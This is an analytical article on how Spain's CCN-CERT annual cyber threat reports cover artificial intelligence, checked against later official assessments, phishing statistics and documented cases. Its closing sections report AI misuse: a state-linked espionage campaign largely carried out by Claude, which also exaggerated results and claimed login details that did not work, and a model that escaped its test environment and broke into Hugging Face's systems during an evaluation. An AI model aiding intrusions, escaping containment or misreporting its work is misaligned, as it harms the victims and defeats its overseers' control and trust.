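# Artificial intelligence in Spain's annual "Ciberamenazas y Tendencias" cyber threat reports

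## What the reports are and how they are put together

*Ciberamenazas y Tendencias* ("Cyberthreats and Trends") is a series of reports on cyberattacks from CCN-CERT, the team that responds to computer security incidents in the Spanish public sector. Each edition covers roughly a year of attacks, including who attacked whom and which methods and software flaws they used, and describes what CCN-CERT expects to come next. Artificial intelligence is one of many subjects in the series. CCN-CERT's sources vary widely in quality, so the reliability of a statement about AI depends a good deal on its source.

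### CCN-CERT and its remit

A CERT, or computer emergency response team, deals with attacks on networks and computers and warns others about new attacks. CCN-CERT belongs to the Centro Criptológico Nacional (CCN), Spain's National Cryptologic Centre, which is part of the intelligence service, the Centro Nacional de Inteligencia (CNI). The director of the CNI also heads the CCN, as Villalba Fernández and Corchado Rodríguez point out. The CNI answers to the Ministry of Defence, according to a press note from ISMS Forum (2022), a Spanish information security association.

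In *Ciberseguridad. Evolución y tendencias* (2021), Javier Candau, then head of the CCN's cybersecurity department, traces the legal basis to Law 11/2002, which made the CNI responsible for coordinating the public bodies that use encryption and for the security of their information technology. Royal Decree 421/2004, published in the official state gazette (BOE, 2004), defined the CCN. Its director certifies the security of information technology and of cryptographic products, and monitors compliance with the rules on classified information. The government set up CCN-CERT in 2006. Since 2010, CCN-CERT has also had duties under the National Security Scheme (Esquema Nacional de Seguridad), the minimum security rules for public bodies, which the government rewrote in 2022. Public bodies must report incidents, and CCN-CERT must act quickly on them.

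The 2023 edition (Centro Criptológico Nacional, 2023) cites Law 40/2015 as the basis for CCN-CERT's current remit, which covers incidents affecting any public body or public company. CCN-CERT works with CNPIC, the national centre for protecting critical infrastructure, when a public body also runs such infrastructure. *Ciberamenazas y Tendencias 2021*, a set of slides (Candau, 2021), adds classified systems and, again together with CNPIC, companies in strategic sectors. Most private victims fall outside this remit. Even a private firm that supplies a public body reports its incidents to a different team, INCIBE-CERT, according to slides from the Junta de Andalucía, the regional government of Andalusia. CCN-CERT may therefore never receive a report when a fraudster imitates a company director's voice to obtain a bank transfer.

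### The editions

CCN-CERT names each edition for the year it appears, but most of the content covers the previous year. The oldest edition listed here is CCN-CERT's *Cyberthreats and Trends Edition 2017* (2017), which the government posted on its Transparency Portal that July. Telefónica's *Cybersecurity*, an article on the outlook for 2022, cites the 2021 edition, and silicon.eu's *The 5 Most Common Cyberattacks in 2022* (2022) cites the 2022 edition.

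| Edition | Report number | Publication | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | IA-16/17 | On the Transparency Portal, 4 July 2017 | 2016, if it follows the usual pattern |
| 2020 | – | 2020 | 2019 and early 2020 |
| 2021 | – | 2021 | 2020, if it follows the usual pattern |
| 2022 | – | 2022 | 2021 |
| 2023 | IA-35/23 | November 2023 | 2022 |

The naming of the reports confuses people. The 2022 edition gives a count of 28,695 software vulnerabilities for 2021, 23% more than in 2020, but silicon.eu published the figure under a line that dated the increase to 2022.

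The 2023 edition is a single document but carries two report numbers. Most pages bear IA-35/23, while over a dozen, mainly those with charts and tables, bear IA-04/23. Perhaps CCN-CERT opened the file early in 2023 under the lower number and missed those pages when it renumbered the rest, though this is a guess.

Similar titles also cause confusion. CSIRT-CV's *Informe de actividades, ciberamenazas y tendencias 2024* (2025) comes from the Valencian regional government's response team and belongs to a separate series. Candau's 2021 slides have the same title as an edition, but they are from a talk. Candau's later slides, in *Ciberamenazas 2024*, are also from a talk.

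### Terms

Phishing means sending messages that impersonate a trusted sender to obtain credentials, money or access. *Cybersecurity balance 2022*, from INCIBE, the national institute that serves citizens and companies, uses the word only for email. The 2023 edition also covers "smishing", which is phishing by text message, and "spear phishing", in which the attacker tailors the message to a particular target.

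Social engineering means deceiving people, rather than breaking software, to get into a system or obtain money. In one case in the 2023 edition, members of Lazarus, a North Korean group, approached people on LinkedIn and asked them to download a file from a cloud service. The file then loaded malicious code. Most intrusions combine deceit with a technical step in this way.

A deepfake is an image, recording or video made or altered with AI to pass for a real person. Deepfakes are one product of generative AI, which produces text, code, images, audio or video on request.

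State-linked groups, which security specialists often call advanced persistent threats (APTs), are attackers believed to work for or with a government. The evidence for that link varies from group to group. CCN-CERT places Sandworm in Unit 74455 of Russian military intelligence, and the 2023 edition cites a United States indictment of six officers. CCN-CERT also suggests a possible tie between the activist group Cyber Army of Russia and the Russian group APT28, but on much weaker evidence, which is that the activists leaked data from companies APT28 had already attacked. A group that steals for profit can also be state-linked. CCN-CERT describes BlueNoroff, which steals cryptocurrency, as an arm of North Korean intelligence.

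### How CCN-CERT builds an edition

The 2023 edition has 68 pages. It begins with a summary and a page on CCN-CERT, followed by a short chapter on the events of 2022. The chapter mainly covers the war in Ukraine, but also ransomware (malicious software that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays), the fall in cryptocurrency prices and the release of ChatGPT.

The chapter on threat actors takes up more than half of the document. It starts with state actors, covering five Russian groups, then Mustang Panda and Lazarus, then a table of campaigns by twelve more groups. It then turns to crime, with sections on the trade in stolen passwords, the main ransomware gangs, and Spanish victims such as the research council CSIC and the network that serves the courts. The chapter closes with hacktivists, who attack for a political cause. In 2022 these were largely pro-Russian volunteers who flooded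 websites with traffic. They said their targets included the Spanish Ministry of Defence's website.

The next ten pages cover alert figures and software vulnerabilities. Four pages cover new developments in attack methods: tampering with suppliers' software, attacks on cloud services, networks of hijacked household devices, and civilians joining a war. A chapter on trends for 2023 has seven headings, and the edition ends with two pages of conclusions. AI gets one page among the events of the year, half a page among the trends, and a sentence in the conclusions.

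### Where the evidence comes from

The reports include CCN-CERT's own observations, which no other publisher could supply. These centre on a table of notifications from its early warning service, which monitors the networks of participating organisations. The figures below condense the table in the 2023 edition. A trojan is a harmful program disguised as a harmless one, and a remote access tool lets an attacker control the machine.

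| Notifications in 2022 | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojans | 786 | 916 | 279 | 1,513 |
| Remote access tools | 308 | 246 | 132 | 453 |
| Ransomware | 36 | 71 | 20 | 41 |
| All other types | 306 | 187 | 109 | 565 |
| Total | 1,436 | 1,420 | 540 | 2,572 |

CCN-CERT reads these numbers as an upward trend over the year. The total was higher in the last quarter than in the first, but it fell by 62% in the summer and then rose almost fivefold. Attackers may have been less active in the summer, or the service may have gained members or better sensors in the autumn. There is no way to tell, because the edition doesn't state how many organisations the service monitors.

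Figures like these can show which malicious programs reached Spanish public networks, but not how they got there. The table sorts alerts by type of program and has no row for phishing or AI, so a trojan that arrived with an email written by a language model would be listed only as a trojan. A rise or fall in the table is therefore not evidence either way about attackers' use of AI.

Other CCN figures use different units. Candau's 2021 slides give 82,530 incidents for 2020, 64 of them critical, and more than 70,000 for 2021, more than 100 of them critical. The notifications in the 2022 table add up to 5,968, but they include only one service's alerts about malicious programs, so the lower total is not evidence of a collapse in attacks.

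The accounts of Spanish cases are only partly first-hand. CCN-CERT writes that its tracking of a criminal with the alias theskull77 led to the group that broke into the courts' network. It cites the Interior Ministry for the arrest in that case, and its account of an attack on a Catalan hospital consortium starts from press reports. As part of an intelligence service, CCN-CERT may well know more about such cases than it publishes.

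Much of the rest is second-hand. Most of the edition's footnotes, of which there are about sixty, cite security companies, news sites and foreign agencies. One cites an earlier CCN-CERT report. The clearest example of second-hand material is a chart by Mandiant, an American security company, which CCN-CERT reprints. It shows how many zero-days (flaws that the manufacturer does not yet know about and so has not fixed) attackers exploited each year from 2012 to 2022. CCN-CERT concludes that the 2022 total was lower than the record set in 2021 but much higher than the 2020 total.

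Mandiant can see far more of the world than a Spanish government team can, so it is sensible to borrow its chart. But the chart counts only detected cases, so the line would rise with better detection as well as with more attacks, and nothing in it is specific to Spain. Vendor reports (analyses by companies that sell security or technology products) are at their best when they examine a single attack in detail, because other specialists can then check the code. Their totals depend on who the companies' customers are, and alarming totals can help the companies sell their products.

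CCN-CERT sometimes draws stronger conclusions from other sources' figures than they support. Citing an article from BCS, the British professional body for computing, it reports that ransomware attacks rose by 42% in 2022 while the cost of an incident fell from $4.63 million to $4.54 million. It infers that companies are better prepared and that ransomware has become less profitable. But the drop is only about 2%, and by CCN-CERT's own footnote the cost consists of detection and lost service, which are the victim's expenses and a poor measure of what the criminals earn.

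Several figures have no stated source, including a ranking of the most common malicious programs, with Emotet first at 29.57%, and the ransomware gangs' shares of attacks. Without a source, readers can't tell whether these figures describe Spain or the world. CCN-CERT attributes 63% of attacks to LockBit, ALPHV, Hive, Conti and Vice Society, but the shares it lists for them add up to 58%. This small discrepancy suggests that nobody checked every number closely.

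The reports also include forecasts. CCN-CERT expected more ransomware gangs in 2023, more attacks on industrial control systems, and fewer hacktivist attacks as the war dragged on. It gives no probabilities for these forecasts and few figures that would let anyone check them afterwards. The forecasts show what an informed defender was worried about at the time, but they are not evidence of what attackers later did.

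The trends chapter makes this distinction harder to keep because it mixes predictions with things that had already happened. Under ransomware, for instance, CCN-CERT notes that the gang Cl0p had stepped up its attacks in early 2023, and under industrial systems it describes a malicious program that Mandiant analysed in May of that year. Readers therefore need to check whether each sentence is a prediction or a claim about something already observed and, if it was observed, who observed it.

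### The delay

The 2023 edition is dated November 2023, by which time attacks from 2022 were between 11 and 22 months old. Its chapter headed "Trends 2023" was therefore published near the end of the year it names.

Some delay is unavoidable, but this one was longer than necessary. The Departamento de Seguridad Nacional's *Informe Anual de Seguridad Nacional 2022* (2023), the government's general security review of the same year, came out in March, eight months earlier. The delay did let CCN-CERT include a March 2023 arrest in the case of the courts' network and an American advisory from May on Snake, a spying tool that the Russian group Turla had been using. A later account of such subjects can be better, because investigators often need months to work out who was behind an intrusion and groups like Turla keep their tools for years.

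The delay between the year under review and publication matters more for generative AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so CCN-CERT could have observed attacks using it for only about a month of that year. The edition appeared a year after the release, but it includes later developments only if the authors added them while writing. If the edition documents few attacks that used AI, this timing alone could explain it, and we can infer very little about what attackers were doing by the end of 2023.

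## What successive editions say about AI

CCN-CERT was writing about AI in cyberattacks about two years before ChatGPT was released, but it is hard to establish how much it wrote. The 2023 edition can be read closely, and its passages on AI are short and general. In them, CCN-CERT says that attackers are using AI but does not link AI to any particular attack or to phishing.

### Before ChatGPT

Evidence about the earlier editions is incomplete. The Transparency Portal's entry for the 2017 edition (CCN-CERT, 2017) is only a catalogue record and does not show whether the edition mentioned AI. There is even less evidence for the 2018 and 2019 editions.

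A published summary of the 2020 edition lists seven main points, including state propaganda, fraud against companies, the effects of the pandemic and AI in security. CCN-CERT presented AI in security as both a need and a trend, for attackers as well as defenders. The summary gives no example of how attackers might use AI and doesn't mention deepfakes. It covers AI in one line, which could represent a whole chapter of the report or a single paragraph, so we can't tell how seriously CCN-CERT took the subject.

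For 2021, the nearest substitute for the edition is Candau's talk of the same name, which leaves out most of what a report would contain. His slides mention AI only as a tool for defenders, listing "AI-based solutions" among CCN-CERT's own tools on a slide with headings such as audit, detection and surveillance. His example of a typical ransomware attack from May 2021 involves no AI. The intruders buy stolen login details on the black market, enter through a remote connection, obtain administrator rights, copy the data and then encrypt it. That is a fair description of the attacks CCN-CERT was dealing with, but it doesn't show what the 2021 edition contained on AI.

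Candau also wrote an article that year and listed AI among its roughly seventeen keywords, just before disinformation. The keyword alone doesn't show whether he had attackers or defenders in mind. Silicon.eu cites the 2022 edition for a count of software vulnerabilities, which has no bearing on AI.

### AI among the events of 2022

In the 2023 edition, the Centro Criptológico Nacional highlights five developments of 2022 besides the war. AI comes first, on page 9, ahead of hacktivism, changes in cybercrime, ransomware and zero-days, but the one-page executive summary doesn't mention it.

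The entry starts with the release of what CCN-CERT calls "ChatGPT 3.5" (GPT-3.5 was the underlying model) and gives OpenAI's figure of a million users within five days. The figure is a good measure of public curiosity, but it does not show how many of those users were criminals or what they managed to do.

CCN-CERT then writes that the information security world quickly saw ChatGPT's possibilities, especially for developing offensive and defensive capabilities. This presumably means help with writing code, since ChatGPT could write a program that scans a network for weaknesses as readily as one that looks for intruders. CCN-CERT adds that many functions were blocked within days to prevent harmful use, but it doesn't specify which functions or discuss whether users got around the blocks. The second omission matters more, because blocks that are easy to evade would leave attackers about as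 well equipped as before.

In a sentence from the entry that is repeated in large type, CCN-CERT writes that ChatGPT's release looks like only the beginning of AI's involvement in cybersecurity, for attackers and defenders alike. Taken literally, this contradicts CCN-CERT's record, since the 2020 edition had already presented AI as a trend on both sides and Candau was showing AI-based tools in 2021. CCN-CERT refers back to earlier editions or the previous year's findings when it discusses Lazarus, cryptocurrency mining and attacks through suppliers, but not when it discusses AI. Perhaps CCN-CERT meant generative AI, in which case the sentence is reasonable.

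The entry ends with tools that generate voice, images or video. CCN-CERT names Midjourney and Dall-E, which produce pictures from a written description, and notes how realistic the images can be, but doesn't describe any harmful use of them. The edition contains neither the word "deepfake" nor any case of a faked voice or video.

That gap is surprising in a report so focused on Ukraine. In March 2022 a fake video circulated in which President Zelensky appeared to tell Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. It was crude and the Ukrainian government quickly disowned it, but it was a public example of a deepfake in the war CCN-CERT was describing. CCN-CERT does mention disinformation campaigns as part of that war, but does not explain how the material was made.

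### The mistake about Whisper

CCN-CERT gives Whisper as its example of a voice tool and wrongly describes it as imitating the human voice. Whisper cannot produce sound. OpenAI's paper on it, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), by Alec Radford and colleagues, describes a system that turns recorded speech into text and can also translate speech from other languages into English. The researchers trained it on 680,000 hours of audio paired with transcripts.

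A criminal could still use Whisper to transcribe hours of stolen recordings and search them for passwords. But a fraudster who wants to phone an accountant in the director's voice needs speech synthesis, a different technology. Voice-imitation programs were already on sale when the edition appeared, so CCN-CERT could easily have chosen a correct example.

The mistake makes the edition a less reliable source on voice fraud, because Whisper is the only voice tool it names, though the general point that AI can generate convincing voices still holds. It also suggests that nobody with a working knowledge of these products checked the page, even though a year had passed since ChatGPT's release.

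### What CCN-CERT expected next

The second entry on AI is on page 65 (listed as page 66 in the contents), in the chapter on trends for 2023. CCN-CERT says that AI has changed how people understand many computing processes, including security. It reports that more security tools now include unsupervised algorithms, which look for patterns in data without examples labelled by people. Some of them use cluster analysis, which sorts similar events into groups. For example, if a computer that normally exchanges small files with two office servers starts sending large ones abroad at night, its activity falls outside its usual group and an analyst can investigate.

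This kind of AI is much older than ChatGPT and doesn't need to generate anything. CCN-CERT then credits chatbots with encouraging the use of machine learning to support analysts. It writes that security tools and services already use ChatGPT or its derivatives to detect threats, and repeats the claim in large type, but doesn't name any of these tools or services.

In the last sentence, CCN-CERT says attackers are using AI to improve their capabilities and work faster, "taking the automation of processes to a new level". That sentence runs to about 50 words in the Spanish text, and part of it is about defence, which also has two paragraphs of its own totalling about 80 words. CCN-CERT doesn't say whether the attackers are states or criminals, or which processes they have automated. The sentence could refer to better phishing messages, faster searches for software flaws or malicious code written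 by a chatbot.

The conclusions briefly mention AI again on page 68. CCN-CERT expects AI, together with new forms of combined military and cyber operations, to lead to "new heights of sophistication", and adds that organisations will have to build these capabilities into their security systems. The grammar is muddled and seems to recommend that organisations install the attackers' capabilities, but it probably means that defenders will need AI too. Like the edition's other forecasts, this one is too vague to check.

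### Looking for AI in the attacks themselves

A general claim about attackers would carry more weight if the edition's many case studies supported it. CCN-CERT describes no use of AI in the campaigns on pages 18 to 53, which contain most of the accounts of state-linked groups, the whole chapter on crime and the alert figures. It also describes none in the Russian campaigns on the preceding pages.

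Much of the phishing was simple. CCN-CERT lists the file names that accompanied three widespread programs for stealing information, and the most common were these:

| Program | Most common file names, with number of samples |
|---|---|
| AgentTesla | SOA.exe (122), Invoice.exe (93), New Order.exe (81) |
| Formbook | DHL Notification_pdf.exe (64), Ziraat Bankasi Swift Mesaji.exe (64), vbc.exe (53) |
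| Snake Keylogger | Invoice.exe (33), file.exe (28), SOA.exe (21) |

The file names are stock business lures, such as "Invoice", that don't take a language model to write. Most are in English, though one of the Formbook names imitates a payment message from a Turkish bank. CCN-CERT counts samples rather than victims, so the table can't show how well the lures worked.

Other attackers put in more effort. Mustang Panda sent documents about diplomatic events, including a file named "China VS Taiwan". A group called APT-C-36 sent Colombians forged notices from a civil court. BlueNoroff approached its targets on LinkedIn, WhatsApp, Discord and Twitter. The extortion group LAPSUS$ sent deceptive text messages, took over victims' phone numbers and paid employees for access. A chatbot might have helped with some of this, especially the forged notices and the online conversations, but CCN-CERT doesn't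 suggest it. Most of these campaigns took place before ChatGPT was available.

CCN-CERT discusses automation in enough detail to help test its statement that AI had taken automation to a new level. LockBit, the most active ransomware gang in the edition, had programmed its malware to spread through a victim's network without an operator guiding each step. Gangs also saved time by buying access from specialist sellers instead of running their own phishing campaigns, which CCN-CERT compares to an automation machine. The first is ordinary programming and the second is division of labour, so neither is evidence for the statement about AI. In its conclusions, CCN-CERT describes criminals' investment in automation without mentioning AI.

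The explanation for state-linked groups is similar and does not involve AI. CCN-CERT attributes their growing sophistication to heavy spending on new tools and to greater use of zero-days, which the groups need because their targets have become better protected.

Machine learning appears once among the attacks, on page 59, as a target. CCN-CERT mentions the compromise of PyTorch, a software library that developers use to build AI systems, as one of several attacks on shared code. It says the aim was to steal information about services and users, particularly the private keys to organisations' Amazon cloud accounts. PyTorch attracted attackers because many programmers install it, and the theft would have worked much the same way with a library unrelated to AI. The edition also mentions eVorog, a Telegram chatbot that Ukrainian civilians used to report the positions of Russian troops, but doesn't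 present it as AI.

### Can the lack of evidence be excused?

Neither of the two AI entries has a footnote, but CCN-CERT uses few footnotes in either chapter. Only one of the five developments of 2022 has a footnote where it first appears, and three of the seven trends have none.

CCN-CERT later supports what it says about some other threats. It mentions BlueNoroff's cryptocurrency thefts without a source on page 10, but on page 21 it gives references and describes the group's methods. It also spends several pages on cases of hacktivism and ransomware. However, it says nothing about attackers' use of AI between page 9 and page 65, so the claim on page 65 has no evidence to support it.

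One defence is that little had been documented. This is convincing for the review of 2022, because ChatGPT appeared so late that year.

It works less well for the trends entry. CCN-CERT was still adding sourced material from 2023, such as a Microsoft analysis of the Chinese group Volt Typhoon dated 24 May, almost six months after ChatGPT's release. More importantly, CCN-CERT wrote that attackers *are* using AI, not that they probably would, and that claim needs at least one example.

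The statement about attackers' use of AI in 2023 is unsupported, but it could still be true, and AI use is hard to prove. Analysts can't tell from a fluent phishing message whether a person or a program wrote it, and they usually can't tell from malicious code either. CCN-CERT might therefore have dealt with attacks that involved AI without being able to prove it, or it might have had proof that it couldn't publish.

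Later events don't provide the missing support either. *Puede colapsar las defensas* (del Castillo, 2026) describes Spanish police and the CNI confronting attacks with AI in October 2026, almost three years after the 2023 edition came out. CCN-CERT may have been right early, but it would be a mistake to cite that edition as proof that such attacks were already under way in Spain when it was published.

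### Coverage before and after 2022

The clearest change after ChatGPT is that CCN-CERT had specific AI products to write about. The 2020 summary refers to AI only in general terms, whereas the 2023 edition names ChatGPT, Dall-E, Midjourney and Whisper and discusses tools that anyone could use. The 2023 edition devotes a page and a half to AI, but finding out whether that is more or less than in 2020 would require the full text of the earlier editions.

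In 2020 CCN-CERT expected AI to matter to both attackers and defenders, and it wrote much the same in 2023. ChatGPT made the expectation more concrete for defenders, as CCN-CERT could now describe AI helping analysts to detect threats. The 2023 edition is still vague about how attackers would use AI, and it has nothing specific on the uses that worry most people, such as personalised phishing and cloned voices.

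The comparison can't yet go beyond 2023. The series continued, and the press reported on the 2024 edition's account of Chinese espionage, but that coverage doesn't show whether CCN-CERT had by then found an attack it could tie to AI.

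## How the claims compare with other evidence

By the end of 2026, government departments, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, the Spanish parliament, police officers and security companies had all addressed AI in cyberattacks. They broadly support CCN-CERT's claim that attackers use AI, but few of them measured how often attackers use it or whether victims are worse off as a result.

### Official assessments

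The *Informe Anual de Seguridad Nacional 2024* (Departamento de Seguridad Nacional, 2025) is the Spanish government's annual review of sixteen threats to the country. Its introduction singles out AI and generative AI among the new technologies that make threats easier to carry out. The examples it gives are tools for creating disinformation and networks of automated accounts that spread it. The introduction also covers cyberattacks on government bodies and on technology and defence companies, as well as the growth of computer fraud, but doesn't connect either to AI. Its closest statement is that organised criminals use new technologies to achieve their aims and to make themselves harder to identify.

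The introduction to the Departamento de Seguridad Nacional's *Informe Anual de Seguridad Nacional 2025* (2026) is more emphatic. The department writes that faster technological change altered both the scale and the nature of cyberthreats in 2025. In the next sentence, which is again about disinformation, it writes that AI has gone from producing content to supporting whole campaigns, from strategy to daily operations. The department doesn't quite write that AI changed the scale of cyberattacks, though a reader could easily conclude this from the two sentences together.

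The 2025 report also includes a survey of 806 experts, who rated the vulnerability of cyberspace above 4 out of 5 for impact and close to 4 for probability. These scores are opinions, and AI can't be the main reason for them, since cyberspace and disinformation had ranked at or near the top for five years. The two reports also aren't fully independent of CCN-CERT, because its parent service, the CNI, helped to write both.

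The European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) is further removed from CCN-CERT and provides more figures. Its *Threat Landscape 2026*, which covers 2025, attributes 57.3% of recorded activity to ideology, 29.3% to money and 5.9% to state-linked espionage (ENISA, 2026). Much of the ideological activity consisted of flooding websites with traffic, which attackers were doing long before generative AI. In its discussion of social engineering, ENISA gives phishing a share of 77.8%. Its summary gives no percentage for AI and notes only that criminals, state-linked groups and the people behind disinformation campaigns continued to build AI into their work.

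In November 2026 ENISA published a broader assessment of 2025 and 2026. According to Kitson (2026), in *European cyber security watchdog*, ENISA found that criminals were using AI to write highly convincing phishing messages, make deepfake audio and video, build deceptive websites, find software flaws faster and develop malware. This list is far more specific than anything on attackers in CCN-CERT's 2023 edition, but it doesn't show which uses are common or which cause losses.

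Anadolu Ajansı's *AB Siber Güvenlik Ajansı*, a Turkish news agency's account of the same assessment, gives more weight to software flaws. It quotes ENISA's warning that better AI models are speeding up the discovery and exploitation of flaws. ENISA had raised the same concern in July. CISO Community's *Cybersecurity in the Frontier AI Era, the view of ENISA* (2026) summarises the agency's view that the most advanced models compress the "vulnerability management lifecycle", the time it takes to find a flaw, fix it and install the fix. If attackers can exploit a flaw within hours, an organisation that installs updates once a month faces a new risk, even if its staff never fall for a phishing email. CCN-CERT covered AI and zero-days as separate subjects in 2023, but by 2026 ENISA was treating them together.

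### Expert testimony

Specialists who deal with attacks may know of cases that never reach a published report. The Spanish parliament drew on such specialists for its February 2026 report by the Comisión Mixta de Seguridad Nacional, a joint committee of both chambers. A working group of the committee studied cyberspace threats in the era of AI and quantum computing. Its mandate was to hear a wide range of witnesses, including people from the public sector and the courts, organise their testimony and recommend improvements.

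Testimony of this kind can partly fill a gap left by CCN-CERT's remit, which excludes fraud against private citizens. A witness from the courts, for example, may have seen such frauds carried out with voice or video. But agreement among many witnesses is weaker evidence than it looks, because specialists read the same vendor reports and several may repeat one company's finding.

The police and CNI specialists who spoke to del Castillo in October 2026 warned that attacks using AI could make the country's defences collapse and that the next 12 to 18 months would be decisive. That period ends between October 2027 and April 2028, so the forecast can't be checked yet. Some of these specialists belong to the CNI, as CCN-CERT does, so their warning is best read as an update of CCN-CERT's position.

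British officials have been similarly urgent. Huergo (2026), in *Richard Horne, experto en ciberseguridad*, quotes Horne, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as warning that organisations have "months, not years" to protect their systems against AI. Horne's access to secret reporting is a good reason to take the warning seriously. But his job also includes persuading slow organisations to act, and citing a short deadline helps him do that.

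### The 82.6% figure

Reports credit the Catalan Cybersecurity Agency, the regional government's security body, with the finding that 82.6% of emails with malicious links use generative AI. The same number appears in the 2025 phishing report of KnowBe4, an American company that sells security training and email filtering. KnowBe4's figure describes phishing emails it analysed over about five months, up to February 2025. Two separate studies are unlikely to match to one decimal place, so the Catalan figure is probably KnowBe4's, in which case it does not measure email in Catalonia or in Spain.

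The claim's meaning also changed as it was repeated. KnowBe4 counted phishing emails that showed some use of AI, which is broader than generative AI. The count could include a message that a criminal wrote and a program only polished. Also, not every phishing email has a link, since some carry an attachment or just a phone number to call.

Any figure like this is inferred from the messages themselves. A company can run the text through a program that estimates whether AI wrote it, or look for signs such as hundreds of slightly different versions of one message. Neither method is conclusive, because simple template software can also vary a message and AI detectors work badly on short texts. Egress, an email security company that KnowBe4 later bought, estimated in 2023 that 71.4% of phishing emails were too short for detectors to work reliably or at all.

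Some invented error rates show how much this matters. Suppose a detector recognises 95% of the emails that AI wrote and flags 82.6% of a large batch. The true share of AI-written emails then depends on how often the detector wrongly flags a person's writing:

| Human-written emails wrongly flagged | True share written by AI |
|---|---|
| 5% | 86% |
| 25% | 82% |
| 50% | 72% |
| 75% | 38% |

The estimated share of phishing emails that use AI stays high even if the detector is mediocre. It would fall sharply only if the detector mistook most human writing for AI, which is a real possibility with short, formulaic business emails. It is therefore reasonable to believe that AI use in phishing was widespread by early 2025, but not to treat the estimate as accurate to a decimal place.

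Even an exact figure for the share of messages that use AI wouldn't measure harm. A gang might send 10,000 messages a month and deceive 20 people. If it starts using a chatbot for 8,260 of those messages and still deceives 20 people, the AI share rises from zero to 82.6% but the number of victims stays the same. To estimate the added harm, we would need to know whether AI lets criminals send more messages or makes each message more likely to work.

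Fredrik Heiding and colleagues tested the second possibility in a 2024 experiment with 101 participants. Ordinary bulk phishing messages got 12% of recipients to click on a link. Messages that human experts tailored to the recipient got 54%, as did messages that an AI system researched and wrote by itself. AI was no more persuasive than a skilled person, but it was much cheaper. A criminal who could previously afford only bulk messages could now send tailored ones and, if real victims behaved like the participants, get more than four times as many clicks. The groups were small and the experiment measured clicks rather than losses, but it comes much closer to measuring harm than the 82.6% figure does.

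### Documented cases

Individual cases can show that a particular use of AI happened and what it cost. In April 2025 Spain's Policía Nacional announced six arrests over an investment fraud that had taken about €19 million from 208 people. The suspects had allegedly promoted fake cryptocurrency investments with AI-made advertisements in which well-known people seemed to recommend them. The police attributed the fraud to the six after an investigation that began with a victim's complaint. This attribution has a better basis than those in most vendor reports because investigators can seize computers and follow payments, but the arrests do not establish that the suspects are guilty.

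The deepfake advertisements were only one part of the €19 million fraud. They drew people in, and members of the gang then posed as financial advisers and persuaded them to keep paying. Fraudsters were misusing celebrities' photographs in the same way before deepfakes existed. The case proves that criminals in Spain had profited from deepfakes, but it can't show how much less they would have stolen without them.

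The evidence on criminals who break into networks comes mostly from companies. The Standard CIO (2026) describes an incident documented by Check Point, an Israeli security company. One attacker used one AI system to attack and another to process the stolen information, and ran more than 5,000 automated commands. The operation exposed tax information, civil registers, medical records and electoral infrastructure. Check Point concludes that one person did what used to take a team of specialists. This conclusion comes from a vendor, but it is based on a detailed account of a single attack.

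The best-known case involving a state-linked group is an espionage campaign that TeleSemana's *¿En cuenta regresiva?* (2026) describes as directed almost entirely by AI. Anthropic, the American company whose Claude model the attackers used, disclosed the campaign in November 2025 and attributed it with high confidence to a group working for the Chinese state. Anthropic reported that the attackers got into a small number of their about thirty targets, and estimated that AI had done 80 to 90% of the work.

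Anthropic could see what the attackers asked Claude to do, so its account of how they used AI is strong evidence. Its account of who directed the attack is less convincing, because it published little technical evidence that outsiders could use to check the link to China. Anthropic also reported that Claude had exaggerated some results and claimed to have found login details that didn't work, so the attackers still had to check its output and lost some of the time they had saved.

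A smaller case has a firmer attribution. In July 2025 CERT-UA, Ukraine's government response team, reported a malicious program that used a language model while searching infected computers for documents. CERT-UA linked the program, with moderate confidence, to APT28, the Russian group that also appears in CCN-CERT's 2023 edition. Google later reported the program and named the same group. According to TVR, a Chilean news site, Google also found government-backed attackers and criminals experimenting with AI at every stage of an attack, but described the development as still early.

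Some incidents in such lists don't belong there. TeleSemana takes the espionage campaign from an index by the American consultancy Booz Allen. The index also includes an AI model that escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This happened during an evaluation by OpenAI, and no criminal or government directed it, so it is good evidence of what AI can do but no evidence of how attackers were using it.

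The published cases also can't show how often attackers use AI. Companies such as Anthropic and Google can observe misuse of their own models, but they have no record of an attacker who runs a freely available model on a private computer. The cases therefore over-represent attackers who used commercial services and were careless or unlucky enough to be noticed.

### Were attackers faster and more automated?

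CCN-CERT wrote in 2023 that AI was helping attackers work faster and taking automation to a new level. The most direct test of this claim is a finding by Britain's NCSC, reported in CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). On 24 November 2026 the NCSC described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The NCSC found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and judged that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

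This evidence supports CCN-CERT on speed and, together with the Anthropic and Check Point cases, on automation. It doesn't support the forecast in the edition's conclusions that AI would help bring "new heights of sophistication". Attackers can try many more targets in the same time without becoming more skilled. The people this puts at risk are those with easily exploited weaknesses who had been safe only because no attacker had reached them.

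The NCSC's finding can be read as compatible with Horne's warning about months rather than years. Familiar defences still work, but organisations have less time to put them in place. Spain may differ from Britain in the details, but attackers who search the whole internet for unprotected systems have little reason to treat the two countries differently.

The rise that the NCSC described began only in September 2026, so it can't confirm what CCN-CERT wrote about 2023. The closest evidence for that year dates from February 2024, when Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had closed accounts belonging to five state-linked groups from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea, again including APT28. The groups had used OpenAI's models for research, translation and help with code, and some had drafted phishing text. Microsoft had not seen any particularly novel attacks as a result.

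Some state-linked attackers were probably using AI when CCN-CERT wrote that they were, and it probably saved them time. But looking things up and translating documents are routine office tasks that fall well short of a new level of automation. That description fits the campaign Anthropic uncovered in 2025 much better than anything on public record from 2023.
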